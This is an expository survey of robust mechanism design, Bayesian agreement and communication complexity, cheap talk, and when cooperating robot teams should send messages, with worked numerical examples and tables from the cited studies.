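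A designer can check a rule against every possible infinite hierarchy of beliefs without listing any of them, by repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never a best reply. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) uses this method in its model.

### What belief-free rules give up

Rules with dominant strategies often cannot balance the budget. Suppose a road would cost 10 and is worth 7 to one neighbour and 6 to another. They should build it, since its total value is 13. Under the standard dominant-strategy rule, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each neighbour reports a value, and if the reports add up to at least 10, each pays 10 minus the other's report. Neither can change their own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But they pay only 4 and 3, so someone else must cover the remaining 3.

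A rule that uses beliefs can close this gap. It pays each player the average benefit their report brings to the others, calculated from the common prior, and collects the money from the others. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), such a rule balances the budget but generally can't also guarantee that everyone wants to take part. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that for a buyer and a seller with private, independent values in overlapping ranges, no rule, even one that uses beliefs, can meet both conditions and make the trade exactly when it is worthwhile.

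Belief-free rules can also cost a seller revenue when bidders' values are correlated. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, recount how Myerson discovered this in the late 1970s by working through three small examples, using 75 cents of the $100 of computer time his university had given him. In the two examples with correlated values, the seller earned as much as if the bidders had no private information.

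A seller can earn more by making bidders bet on each other's reports. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 or 4, with the same correlation as the two firms' costs, so that each thinks it 80% likely that the other's value matches their own. A second-price auction earns 6.4 on average. The seller could instead charge the winner their full reported value, and require anyone who reports 4 to accept a bet that pays them 1 if the other bidder also reports 4 and costs them 4 if the other reports 10. To a bidder with value 4, the bet is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average. A bidder with value 10 who reports 4 gains 0.6 on average from the cheaper item but loses 3 on the bet. Both bidders therefore report truthfully, and the seller earns 7.6 on average, the item's full value to the bidder who values it most.

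The extra 1.2 depends on the seller knowing exactly what the bidders believe. If bidders with value 4 think the probability of a match is 70%, the bet loses them 0.5 on average and they stay away. Bergemann and Morris credit Zvika Neeman with showing that the scheme fails when a bidder's beliefs do not reveal their value. Brooks and Du add that an auction designed for every possible pattern of beliefs would be too complicated to expect anyone to play it properly.

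A seller who judges an auction by its worst-case revenue may lose nothing by ignoring bidders' beliefs. In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (2007), Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely showed that, if the distribution of values meets certain conditions, no auction earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction when bidders hold the beliefs that are worst for the seller. *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a seller who wants to minimize the largest possible gap between what they earn and what they could have earned. One objection is that the worst beliefs may be unlikely. Tilman Börgers has argued that a seller could learn bidders' beliefs during the auction and profit from them, without earning less when those beliefs are the worst.

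Even a second-price auction removes the need for beliefs only if bidders already know what the item is worth to them. Larson and Sandholm mention Sandholm's 1996 result that bidders no longer have a dominant strategy if they can choose whether to do one more computation. For example, an item may be worth 0 or 10 to a bidder, with equal probability, and finding out costs 1. If the only rival bids 1, the bidder should bid 5 without finding out, which gains 4 on average, compared with 3.5 for finding out first. If the rival bids 6, a bid of 5 loses, and finding out first gains 1 on average. The bidder therefore needs a belief about the rival's bid to decide whether to find out the item's value.

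## How many bits players must exchange to share what they know

Players can sometimes ask others what they know instead of inferring it. If the five airlines told one another what they knew about fuel, none of them would have to guess it from dropped routes. But talking takes time, and each player may know thousands of things, only a few of which matter. Computer scientists measure communication in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Honest players need surprisingly few bits to agree, but they can agree without using much of what they know. Players who gain by lying may have to exchange far more.

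### Why two Bayesians cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw. If they learn each other's probabilities by talking, it must also be common knowledge that both report them honestly.

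The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives a short proof. The common-knowledge set is the smallest set of states that commonly known facts leave possible. Alice's information divides this set into groups, and if it is common knowledge that she gives an event probability 1/3, she must give it 1/3 in every group. The event's probability over the whole set is an average of her probabilities in the groups, so it is also 1/3. If Bob's probability is common knowledge too, the same argument shows that it equals the probability over the whole set, so it must be 1/3 as well.

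Two players can know each other's opinions and still disagree if those opinions are not common knowledge. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. The true state is 1, and each player estimates the probability that the state is 3 or 4. Alice has three possible states left, including 3 but not 4, so her probability is 1/3. Bob has four left, including both 3 and 4, so his is 1/2.

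Each of them knows the other's opinion. Alice knows that Bob is in his first group, since 1, 2 and 3 all belong to it. Bob cannot tell whether Alice is in her first group or her second, but her probability is 1/3 in both. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his opinion. He thinks the state might be 4, and if it were, Alice would think it might be 5 or 6, where Bob's probability is 0. Their opinions are not common knowledge, so they can differ.

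Now let them take turns announcing their current probabilities:

| Announcement | States it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would say 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would say 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would now say 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alice says 1/3 twice, and Bob changes his mind only the second time. Once he has said 1/2, everyone knows that the state is between 1 and 4, so if Alice had seen {4, 5, 6}, she would be certain it was 4. When she repeats 1/3 instead, Bob can rule out 4. In the muddy children puzzle, the children learn from a repeated "no" in the same way.

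The final answer of 1/3 is the one they would have reached by pooling everything they knew. They could have reached it faster, since Alice needs only two bits to say which of her three groups she is in. Exchanging opinions saves bits only when the players know much more than they do here.

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Polemarchakis later showed that the opinions need not converge steadily, because any two finite sequences of opinions with the same length and the same final number can come from an honest exchange of this kind.

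### How long the conversation takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* refutes much of Aaronson's initial conjecture that honest people might still disagree because the conversation needed to reach agreement would take too long. He asked how many messages two players need before their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. If they take turns announcing their estimates, 1/(δε²) messages are always enough, regardless of how much each player knows. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages.

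The proof follows one number, the average over the prior of the square of the latest speaker's estimate. Suppose Alice announces her estimate, A, and Bob updates his own to B. Averaged over all the situations in which Alice would have announced that number, Bob's new estimates equal hers. Estimates that vary around an average have a larger mean square than the average itself, and the difference is exactly the mean squared gap:

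average of B² − average of A² = average of (B − A)².

If A and B still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε², so each message raises the average square by at least that much until the players agree. An estimate between 0 and 1 can't have a square above 1, so they agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

In the nine-state example, the average square of Alice's first estimate is 2/27, because she says 1/3 in six of the nine states and 0 in the others. After her announcement, the average square of Bob's estimate is 3/27. The average square of Alice's next estimate is 4/27, and Bob's reply has the same average square because by then they agree in every state.

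The proof also shows how unlike real arguments these conversations are. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Over all the situations in which the conversation could have gone this way, Bob's next estimate averages 90%. (Aaronson says that Alice herself should expect this, which isn't quite right. In the nine-state example she can work out that Bob will answer 1/2 to her 1/3. The proof needs only the average.)

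An exact estimate could have endless decimal places, so Aaronson also gave a version with two bits per message. Both players calculate the estimate of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information. Each then says only whether their own estimate is clearly higher than the onlooker's, clearly lower, or about the same. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but his proof allows up to 3,072 times as many, or about three million when ε = δ = 0.1. He did not try to reduce this factor.

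Players can sometimes agree faster by exchanging something other than their estimates. Aaronson constructed a case in which each announced estimate settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so that the players need nearly 1/ε² messages. In the same case, each player could instead send a single message of about 24 bits when δ = 0.1, however small ε is. The first bits are almost entirely accurate and the later ones are increasingly random, so the information tails off instead of stopping abruptly at a point where the players disagree. Nobody knows how widely this approach works. Aaronson proved only that, whatever method the players use, some cases require a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε).

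With N players who can only talk to their neighbours, the number of messages is at most proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two of them. This limit is 25 times higher for six players in a line (d = 5) than for six players who can all talk directly to each other (d = 1).

These guarantees depend on the common prior being right. The players assign probability δ to failing to agree, and if the truth is something they consider almost impossible, the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree. Aaronson conjectured that if players had to agree in every state, the number of bits would in some cases grow with how much they know.

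### The work behind each message

An estimate is easy to announce but may be hard to calculate. If the state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, an exact Bayesian needs probabilities for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states and must revise them after every message.

Aaronson looked for a conversation that players with limited computing power could imitate. He assumed that each player can evaluate the quantity in any state, and can randomly sample both what the other player might know and what they would know in the other's place. He required that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees both players' information and the whole transcript, be almost unable to tell them from perfect Bayesians.

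The obstacle is that a player may have to say "high" or "medium" when the exact estimate is too close to the boundary for sampling to determine which side it falls on. In Aaronson's solution, even the ideal players add a little random noise to every announcement, so a small error in an estimate only slightly changes the probability of each message. The noise at most doubles the bound on the number of messages.

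To work out what Bob's message implies, Alice samples what he might know and what he would think she might know, as in nested particle filters. She needs one level of sampling for every message, or up to 2,000 levels when ε = δ = 0.1. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the players know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that is a billion for these values. Even if the players only want to be within 0.5 of each other half the time, Aaronson's bound is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ samples.

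He had two replies to the objection that nobody could do this. The first was that later work often makes the first workable method for a problem much faster, and he conjectured that the exponent could come down to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). The second was that real players can probably sample only states that fit the conversation so far, instead of sampling from everything they once thought possible and discarding nearly all of it. The second reply is stronger, because even 1/(δε²) equals 1,000 when ε = δ = 0.1, so the work would still be multiplied by a constant raised to the 1,000th power.

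Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that the least realistic premise of Aumann's theorem is the common prior. His bound on messages supports this conclusion well, but his bound on computation supports it only if the players have a better way of calculating than the one he analysed.

### Agreeing on a poor answer

Aaronson counted only the messages players need to reach agreement, so the answer they agree on may ignore most of what they know. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, and they learn nothing however often they repeat their estimates. Showing each other the coins would have taken two bits and told them whether the coins match.

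In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study communication games in which Alice and Bob each make a private observation and exchange messages. Charlie, who has heard the messages but observed nothing, then chooses an action, and all three get the same payoff. A protocol is a rule for who says what, given what they have seen and heard. The communication complexity of the game, CC, is the fewest bits with which any protocol lets Charlie always choose the best action.

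In one game, Alice and Bob each get a random number, and Charlie has to name the sum. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 999 and only the last three digits of the sum count. Alice knows only her own number, so all 1,000 answers are equally likely to her, and the same is true for Bob. If the payoff is very slightly higher when the correct answer is 000, both immediately recommend 000 regardless of their numbers. Their recommendations agree but reveal nothing, so Charlie is right one time in a thousand, even though Alice and Bob could have told him their numbers in 20 bits.

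Agreement can also be temporary. In another game, Alice and Bob each get a number from 1 to 1,000. The two numbers are either equal or one apart, and Charlie has to say which. Each possible equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each possible differing pair. A player with a number from 2 to 999 thinks the numbers are equal with probability 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and recommends "different". A player with 1 or 1,000 has only one neighbouring number, so the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, and the player recommends "equal".

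So both players nearly always say "different" in the first round, and this is right 57% of the time. If they carry on, the first round shows that neither has 1 or 1,000, the second that neither has 2 or 999, and so on. Their recommendations can change only once the remaining range has shrunk far enough to reach one of their numbers, which takes about 250 rounds, or 500 bits, on average. Two bits would be enough if each player said whether their number is odd or even, because numbers that are at most one apart are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even. Even reading out both numbers would take only 20 bits.

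Bedaywi and colleagues proved that if payoffs are never negative and the players continue until nothing could change their recommendations, they get at least 1/2^(CC/2) of the best possible payoff, where CC is the number of bits the game needs. This is a half for a game that needs two bits and about a thousandth for one that needs 20. The game with the sums shows that the guarantee can't be much better.

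Economists and computer scientists had earlier found conditions under which agreement does lead to good decisions. One condition is that whenever the best fixed action falls short of the best possible payoff, either Alice or Bob could do better by some minimum margin using only their own observation. Each round of recommendations then improves Charlie's average payoff, so it soon gets close to the best possible. The coins and the sums violate this condition, since each player's information is useless without the other's. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that games that meet the condition can be played nearly perfectly with a limited number of bits, however many observations there are. They therefore looked for a method that works whenever a short protocol exists.

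### Finding the right questions

Finding a short protocol is difficult even when one bit is enough. If Alice has 1,000 possible observations, she can divide them into "say yes" and "say no" in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Choosing categories at random doesn't work. Suppose Alice gets a number up to a million and Charlie has to guess whether it belongs to a particular set. One bit from Alice would tell him the answer. But if she sorts the numbers into 1,024 random categories and uses ten bits to send her number's category, there are sets for which Charlie is right at most 51.6% of the time on average.

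Bedaywi and colleagues instead simplify the game until it is easy to talk about. They call this coarsening, and their protocol has three steps:

1. A computer finds a list of yes-or-no questions about Alice's observation and another about Bob's. It replaces each observation with its answers, and each payoff with the average payoff over all the cases that have the same answers.
2. Alice and Bob send their answers.
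3. Charlie takes the action with the highest average payoff, given the answers.

The questions must preserve what matters for short conversations. For any group of Alice's observations, any group of Bob's and any action, the action's total contribution to the average payoff when both observations fall in those groups must differ by at most ε between the real game and the simplified one. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that a number of questions proportional to 1/ε² is always enough, and that a computer can find them in polynomial time. In the game with neighbouring numbers, the single question "Is it odd?" would be enough.

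A protocol with k bits can end in at most 2ᵏ ways. Each ending covers one group of Alice's observations and one of Bob's, so simplifying the game changes the protocol's average payoff by at most 2ᵏ × ε. The best short protocol therefore does nearly as well in the simplified game as in the real one. Sending all the answers does at least as well in the simplified game, because it reveals everything there is to know there. Charlie's average payoff from those answers is the same in the real game, because the simplified payoffs are averages of the real ones.

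If Charlie can accept a payoff up to δ below the best, the number of bits is at most proportional to

2^CC × min(m, 2^CC) / δ²,

where m is the number of actions. With a fixed number of actions, this grows like 2^CC, and it does not depend on the number of observations.

The exponential increase seems to be unavoidable. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, any polynomial-time method for finding perfect protocols must sometimes use nearly 2^CC/4 bits. Their proof uses graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Alice and Bob each get a point, and Charlie has to say whether the two points are identical or linked. If 16 colours are enough for the network, Alice can send her colour in four bits and Bob can reply in one bit whether his point has the same colour. Any perfect protocol with k bits also gives a colouring with at most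 2ᵏ colours, but it is NP-hard to colour such a network with 12,869 colours. So when 16 colours are enough, a five-bit protocol exists, but finding one with 13 bits or fewer is NP-hard.

The hardness result is for perfect decisions, while the coarsening protocol allows a small loss, so the two results cover different cases. The hardness proof relies on correlation between the players' observations, and Bedaywi and colleagues suspect that the problem may be easier when observations are independent.

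The bounds matter less than they seem to for games of practical size. With two actions, CC = 3 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,600 bits before any constant factor. But the computer has to read a full description of the game, which limits each player to perhaps a trillion observations, and 40 bits are enough to identify one of them. Reporting everything therefore takes fewer bits than the guarantee allows in a game small enough to write out. Coarsening helps in such games only if a few questions are enough, as with odd and even numbers.

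### Agreement without a prior

Bedaywi's method and Aaronson's both need the joint distribution of what the players might know. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this requirement with a condition that a program can meet by keeping records. In its example, a doctor and a prediction program discuss one patient after another. For each patient, they take turns giving forecasts until their forecasts are close, and later learn what was wrong with the patient.

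The condition, conversation calibration, concerns long-run frequencies. On the days when the doctor said 0.4 in one round and the program answered 0.6 in the next, the patient must turn out to have the disease 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the doctor's answers to the program. If both give their forecasts in tenths, there are 121 pairs to check in each round. A player with a correct prior who applies Bayes's rule meets the condition automatically, but a player can also meet it without a prior, by correcting forecasts that have been too high or too low in the past. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to add such corrections to any prediction program.

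On all but a fraction δ of days, two calibrated players agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's bound, with days in place of the prior. If there are many possible diagnoses and the players exchange a full list of probabilities, the bound is multiplied by the number of diagnoses. If each instead names only the treatment they would choose, they need at most 1/(εδ) rounds before each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best, however many diagnoses there are. With ε = δ = 0.1 and 100 diagnoses, the bound is 100 rounds instead of 100,000.

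The method requires many similar cases, and the players have to learn the outcome of each one, so it doesn't help with a single negotiation. The longer the players take to agree, the more their agreed forecast improves on the ones they started with. But that forecast can leave out most of what they know. For example, two calibrated players who toss coins every day will both forecast 1/2 every day, agree immediately, and gain no accuracy.

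### When players have reasons to lie

All these protocols assume that the players answer honestly. If the entering firm asked the incumbent whether it was tough, a soft incumbent would say yes to keep the firm out. A tough one would also say yes, so the firm would learn nothing from the answer, however many bits it contained.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when players' interests conflict only partly and they communicate by cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that nobody can check. Suppose a department knows the right size for its budget, t, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Head office sets the budget after hearing from the department and wants it to be as close as possible to t, but the department wants t + b. If the office believed exact figures, the department would report t + b instead of t,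 so the office can't believe them.

Vague statements can be credible. With b = 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the department says "small" if t is below 0.133, "medium" if t is between 0.133 and 0.467, and "large" otherwise. The office responds with the middle of each range, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A department with t = 0.133 wants a budget of 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3. With any smaller t, it prefers to say "small", because the gap between the budgets is wide enough that "medium" would get it much more than it wants. The office's typical error is 0.13, compared with 0.29 if it hears nothing.

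No equilibrium in this game has more than three messages with different meanings, even if the department can write a hundred pages. In general, the number of messages N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1:

| How much too high the department wants its budget (b) | Most messages with different meanings | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.0005 | 32 | 5 |

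Dividing the conflict of interest by 100 allows only about ten times as many messages. There is also always an equilibrium in which the office ignores the department and the department, knowing this, says nothing useful.

Players can communicate more if someone, such as an auctioneer, can commit to rules about what happens after they speak. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of a set of rules can also come from rules under which everyone privately reports their whole type to a mediator and honesty is an equilibrium. The mediator does for each player what that player would have done under the original rules, so nobody has a reason to mislead it.

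The revelation principle lets a designer consider only honest reports, but describing a full type can take an extremely long message. A bidder for 30 items who cares about combinations may have a different value for each of about a billion bundles. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, notes that communicating such preferences to the auctioneer can be infeasible, and that even when they have a short description, finding the best allocation may be intractable.

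A designer can shorten the reports by asking only for what the decision requires. But selfish players may need to exchange more bits than honest ones to reach the same decision. Suppose two bidders have values from 0 to 1,023, each written as ten binary digits. To find out who values the item more, they can read out their digits together, starting with the largest, until the digits differ. This takes about four bits on average. In a second-price auction, however, the winner pays the loser's value, so the loser must also read out the remaining digits, which raises the total to about 12 bits.

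Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal studied this extra communication in 2009 and called it the communication cost of selfishness. They found two sources of it. If honesty has to be best whatever the others' types are, the players must reveal enough for someone to calculate the payments that make it so, as in the example. If honesty only has to be best on average, given each player's beliefs, the protocol may also have to hide information from the players. If the seller in a first-price auction tells the second bidder what the first one bid, the second bidder's reply can be short, but that bidder will then offer just slightly more than the first.

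Fadel and Segal proved that making honesty each player's best choice increases the number of bits exchanged at most exponentially. A conversation of ten bits has at most 1,023 points at which somebody might have to speak. Each player can tell a mediator in advance what they would say at each of their points, and the mediator then plays out the conversation. This takes at most 1,023 bits, and nobody hears anything they could use to change their answers. Fadel and Segal also showed that some decisions require an exponential increase when honesty has to be best on average. They did not know whether this could happen when honesty has to be best whatever the others' types are. Aviad Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can, even with two players.

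Some decisions need very little extra communication. If the aim is to pick the outcome with the greatest total value, someone can pay each player the sum of the other players' values for the chosen outcome. Every player then wants the total to be as large as possible, and the only extra message from each player is one number, their value for that outcome.

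## Teams that pay for each message

Teammates want the same outcome, so they have no reason to mislead each other and don't need to be paid to be honest. But two rescue robots searching a building see different rooms, and the radio link between them may be slow, unreliable or expensive. A robot should send a message only if it's worth more than it costs, and to judge that, the robot needs a belief about what its teammate already knows.

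### One goal, separate histories

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, define it as follows:

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states s that the world can be in;
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each player;
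- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s changes to s′ when the players together take the actions a;
- O(o | s′, a), the probability that they then make the observations o, of which each player sees only its own part;
- R(s, a), one payoff that the whole team shares.

The players also start with the same probabilities for the first state. A plan gives each player an action for every observation history it might have. This history is the player's type. The team doesn't need the nested beliefs of an interactive POMDP, because the players choose the plan together beforehand.

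The number of possible types grows with every step. If each observation has two possible values, a player has one possible history at the start and 16 after four observations. A plan for five steps assigns an action to each of 31 histories, so with three actions each player has 3³¹ plans, or about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plan is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Researchers have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, but they only believe this about NP-complete and PPAD-complete problems.

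The problem changes if players can send each other every observation instantly and for free. They then all have the same history, so one planner can choose everybody's actions. The planner keeps a single belief b over the states and updates it after each step:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o), with the sum running over every state s. P(o) is the probability the planner gave to the observations o.

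Nobody has private information, so the planner needs no beliefs about the players. Planning is still hard, because with six players and three actions each, the planner chooses among 729 joint actions at every step. But sharing information never lowers the best payoff a team can get, because the players could agree to ignore what they hear. Information can hurt a player among rivals, as in the coin-toss game where seeing the coin left a player worse off.

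Even a silent team can be treated as one decision maker. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact reduction in which an imaginary coordinator, who has only the information that all the players share, gives each player a rule for turning private observations into an action. The problem is still hard, because a player with 16 possible histories and three actions has about 43 million such rules at a single step.

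### A price on each message

Claudia Goldman and Shlomo Zilberstein added a list of possible messages to the Dec-POMDP, with a cost for sending each one. Their version generally assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors. The team maximises its payoff minus the cost of its messages. If messages are free, this is the single planner's problem. If messages cost more than the team could ever gain from them, it is the original Dec-POMDP, so the version with messages is at least as hard as the original in the worst case.

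Suppose robots A and B must together lift a beam off a survivor, who is equally likely to be in the east or west wing of a building. The team scores 10 if both robots go to the correct wing and 0 otherwise. Each robot has taken two sensor readings, each correct with probability 0.8. A robot is 94% sure of the wing if its readings agree and still at 50% if they conflict. Without communication, their best plan is for each to go east unless both its readings indicate west.

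| Rule | Payoff before message costs | Average number of messages | Payoff if a message costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | 6.66 | 0 | 6.66 |
| A reports its readings | 8.00 | 1 | 7.00 |
| Both report their readings | 8.96 | 2 | 6.96 |
| A reports, and B replies only if A's readings conflict | 8.96 | 1.32 | 7.64 |
| Both go east unless one reports two west readings; B doesn't report if A has | 8.96 | 0.47 | 8.49 |

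The last rule does as well as sharing everything, with less than a quarter of the messages. A robot reports only if its readings would change what the team does, so its teammate also learns from silence. This works only if both robots know the rule and messages arrive reliably. If A's report gets lost, B still goes east unless both of its own readings indicate west, so A goes west alone about 40% of the time. The rule beats never reporting as long as a message costs less than about 4.9.

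### One small Bayesian game at a time

Comparing five rules by hand is possible for two robots with two readings each, but not for a long mission. Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, replaced the full problem with a series of small Bayesian games, one for each time step. The robots solve each game when they reach it, so planning and acting alternate. Emery-Montemerlo (2005), in *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams*, developed the method, known as the Bayesian game approximation, for real robots. At each step:

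1. Every robot lists the histories that each robot might have, with their probabilities. It uses only what the whole team knows, so all the robots get the same list.
2. For each combination of histories and actions, it adds the expected payoff now to a rough estimate of the payoff later.
3. It solves the resulting Bayesian game, which gives every robot an action for every history. One way is to improve one robot's strategy at a time, holding the others fixed, until no change helps.
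4. Each robot looks up its own history and takes the action listed for it.
5. The robots extend the lists with the new observations that each might have made, drop very unlikely histories, and group similar ones.

As with the incumbent's monthly reports, only the number of readings of each kind matters in the rescue example. After ten readings each, grouping histories with the same counts therefore cuts the number of pairs of histories from about a million to 121 without lowering the payoff. Merging histories that are only similar can lower it.

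The third step can end with a poor strategy. If both robots start by always going east, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, because even a robot with two west readings has a 6% chance of success if it goes east and none if it goes west without its teammate. The team therefore keeps going east and earns 5 instead of 6.66. Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues claim only that their solutions are locally optimal for the chosen estimate of later payoffs.

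That estimate can also mislead the robots. One they used, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the current action. Suppose the rescue robots could stand still for a turn without taking new readings, which lowers their reward by 1. Going now is worth 6.66 on average, so waiting is worth 5.66. QMDP values waiting at 9 because it assumes the robots will know the correct wing next turn, so they keep waiting even though they learn nothing by doing so.

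Emery-Montemerlo's robots also decide during the mission whether to communicate, by weighing the expected gain against the cost of the bandwidth. For robot A, the gain depends on its readings:

| A's readings | Expected payoff if A says nothing | Expected payoff if A reports | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both east | 9.04 | 9.41 | 0.38 |
| Conflicting | 4.80 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Both west | 6.02 | 9.41 | 3.39 |

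If a message costs 1, A reports only when both readings say west. This is A's part of the best rule in the earlier table, and A found it without comparing any rules.

In 2004 Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues tested the method on a simple problem that they could also construct in full, and on more complex problems inspired by robotics. The thesis reports solutions to much larger problems than anyone had solved before, and compares the method with full solutions and simpler heuristics. The method also controlled simulated and physical robots in real time, in a series of increasingly realistic games of tag. Full solutions exist only for very small problems, so nobody knows how much payoff the approximation loses in large ones.

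### Acting alike on different beliefs

In the Bayesian game approximation, each robot chooses its actions based on its own history, so two robots with different data may head for different places. Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, look for a joint action that both robots will choose and that would also be best if they pooled all their data. Their method is for two robots that have shared only some of their observations.

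Suppose two robots want to inspect whichever of two cells they are less sure about. The prior probability of fire is 20% in the right-hand cell and 95% in the lower one. Each robot has privately read the right-hand cell as empty, with a sensor that is correct 75% of the time. From its own reading alone, each puts the probability of fire there at 8%. That is less certain than 95%, so both would go right. If they pooled their readings, the probability would be 3%, which is more certain than 95%, so both would go down.

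A robot using the method doesn't know its teammate's reading, so it considers each possibility:

1. The teammate read "empty" with probability 0.71, in which case going down is best. Otherwise going right is best.
2. The robot picks the likelier action if its probability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the designer sets. With ε = 0.3 the robot needs 0.7, so it chooses down without sending anything. With ε = 0.2 it would communicate.
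3. It then repeats the calculation as its teammate would, for each reading the teammate might have, to find the probability that the teammate will choose the same action. A teammate that read "empty" would also choose down. One that read "fire" would choose right, because the right-hand cell would then be the less certain one whatever the first robot had read.

Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that both robots choose the best action, here 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.51. This is correct only if the two events are independent, but both depend on the same unseen data. In this example, both happen exactly when the teammate's reading is "empty", so the true chance is 0.71. The product is too low here, but in other cases it could be too high.

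The amount of computation grows with the number of possible sets of unshared data for one robot times the number for the other. If each has ten unshared yes-or-no readings, there are about a million combinations, and the robot compares every possible sequence of joint actions for each one. If payoffs depend only on the state of the world, the robot can calculate the value of each sequence from each state once and reuse it.

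They tested the method on a two-by-two grid where each robot had one unshared reading. The score measures how certain the robots are about the fires afterwards, with numbers closer to zero being better:

| Method | Robot 1's own certainty | Certainty with all data pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All data always shared | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| No communication | −1.53 | −1.37 |
| Earlier method that only makes the robots agree | −1.53 | −1.37 |
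| New method, rarely sharing | −1.55 | −1.31 |
| New method, sharing more readily | −1.36 | −1.31 |

The new method found the action that a fully informed team would choose, without the robots sharing data. But each robot then knew slightly less than if it had followed its own judgement, because the benefit appears only when somebody combines the data. A second test therefore makes the robots share data after choosing an action if the missing data would change the expected result enough. The evidence is weak, since the gain from −1.37 to −1.31 is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.16 over 25 runs, and the scenario was picked to show the two kinds of method choosing differently.

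### Sending when beliefs differ

A simpler rule depends only on beliefs, not on actions. In Kaman (2026), *When to Communicate*, a program sends a message to a teammate only if the relative entropy of its belief with respect to the teammate's exceeds a threshold. A neural network learns to produce each belief as a list of eight probabilities. The eight categories have no fixed meaning, because the network learns whatever helps it choose actions.

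Players' beliefs can differ by the same amount in two cases even though a message would help in only one of them. In the rescue example, suppose robot B has conflicting readings and so gives each wing a probability of 0.5. The relative entropy of A's belief from B's is then 0.47 whether A has two east readings or two west readings. With two east readings, both robots go east anyway and a message gains nothing. With two west readings, A goes west while B goes east, and a message from A would raise the payoff from 0 to 9.4 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, A sends nothing in either case. Relative entropy also depends on the order of the two beliefs. The relative entropy of B's belief from A's is 0.75, so B would send a message in both cases, although its conflicting readings are no evidence about the wing.

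Kaman tested the rule on a game where predators search a grid for a motionless prey and see only the squares around them. The rule was compared mainly with IC3Net, a program that learns by trial and error when to send a message.

| Program | Success rate, 5 predators on a 10×10 grid | Success rate, 10 predators on a 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 89% | 31% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 86% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 85% | 35% |
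| Threshold 0.5 | 87% | 42% |
| Threshold 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
| Always sends (CommNet) | 18% | 0% |
| Never sends | 0% | 0% |

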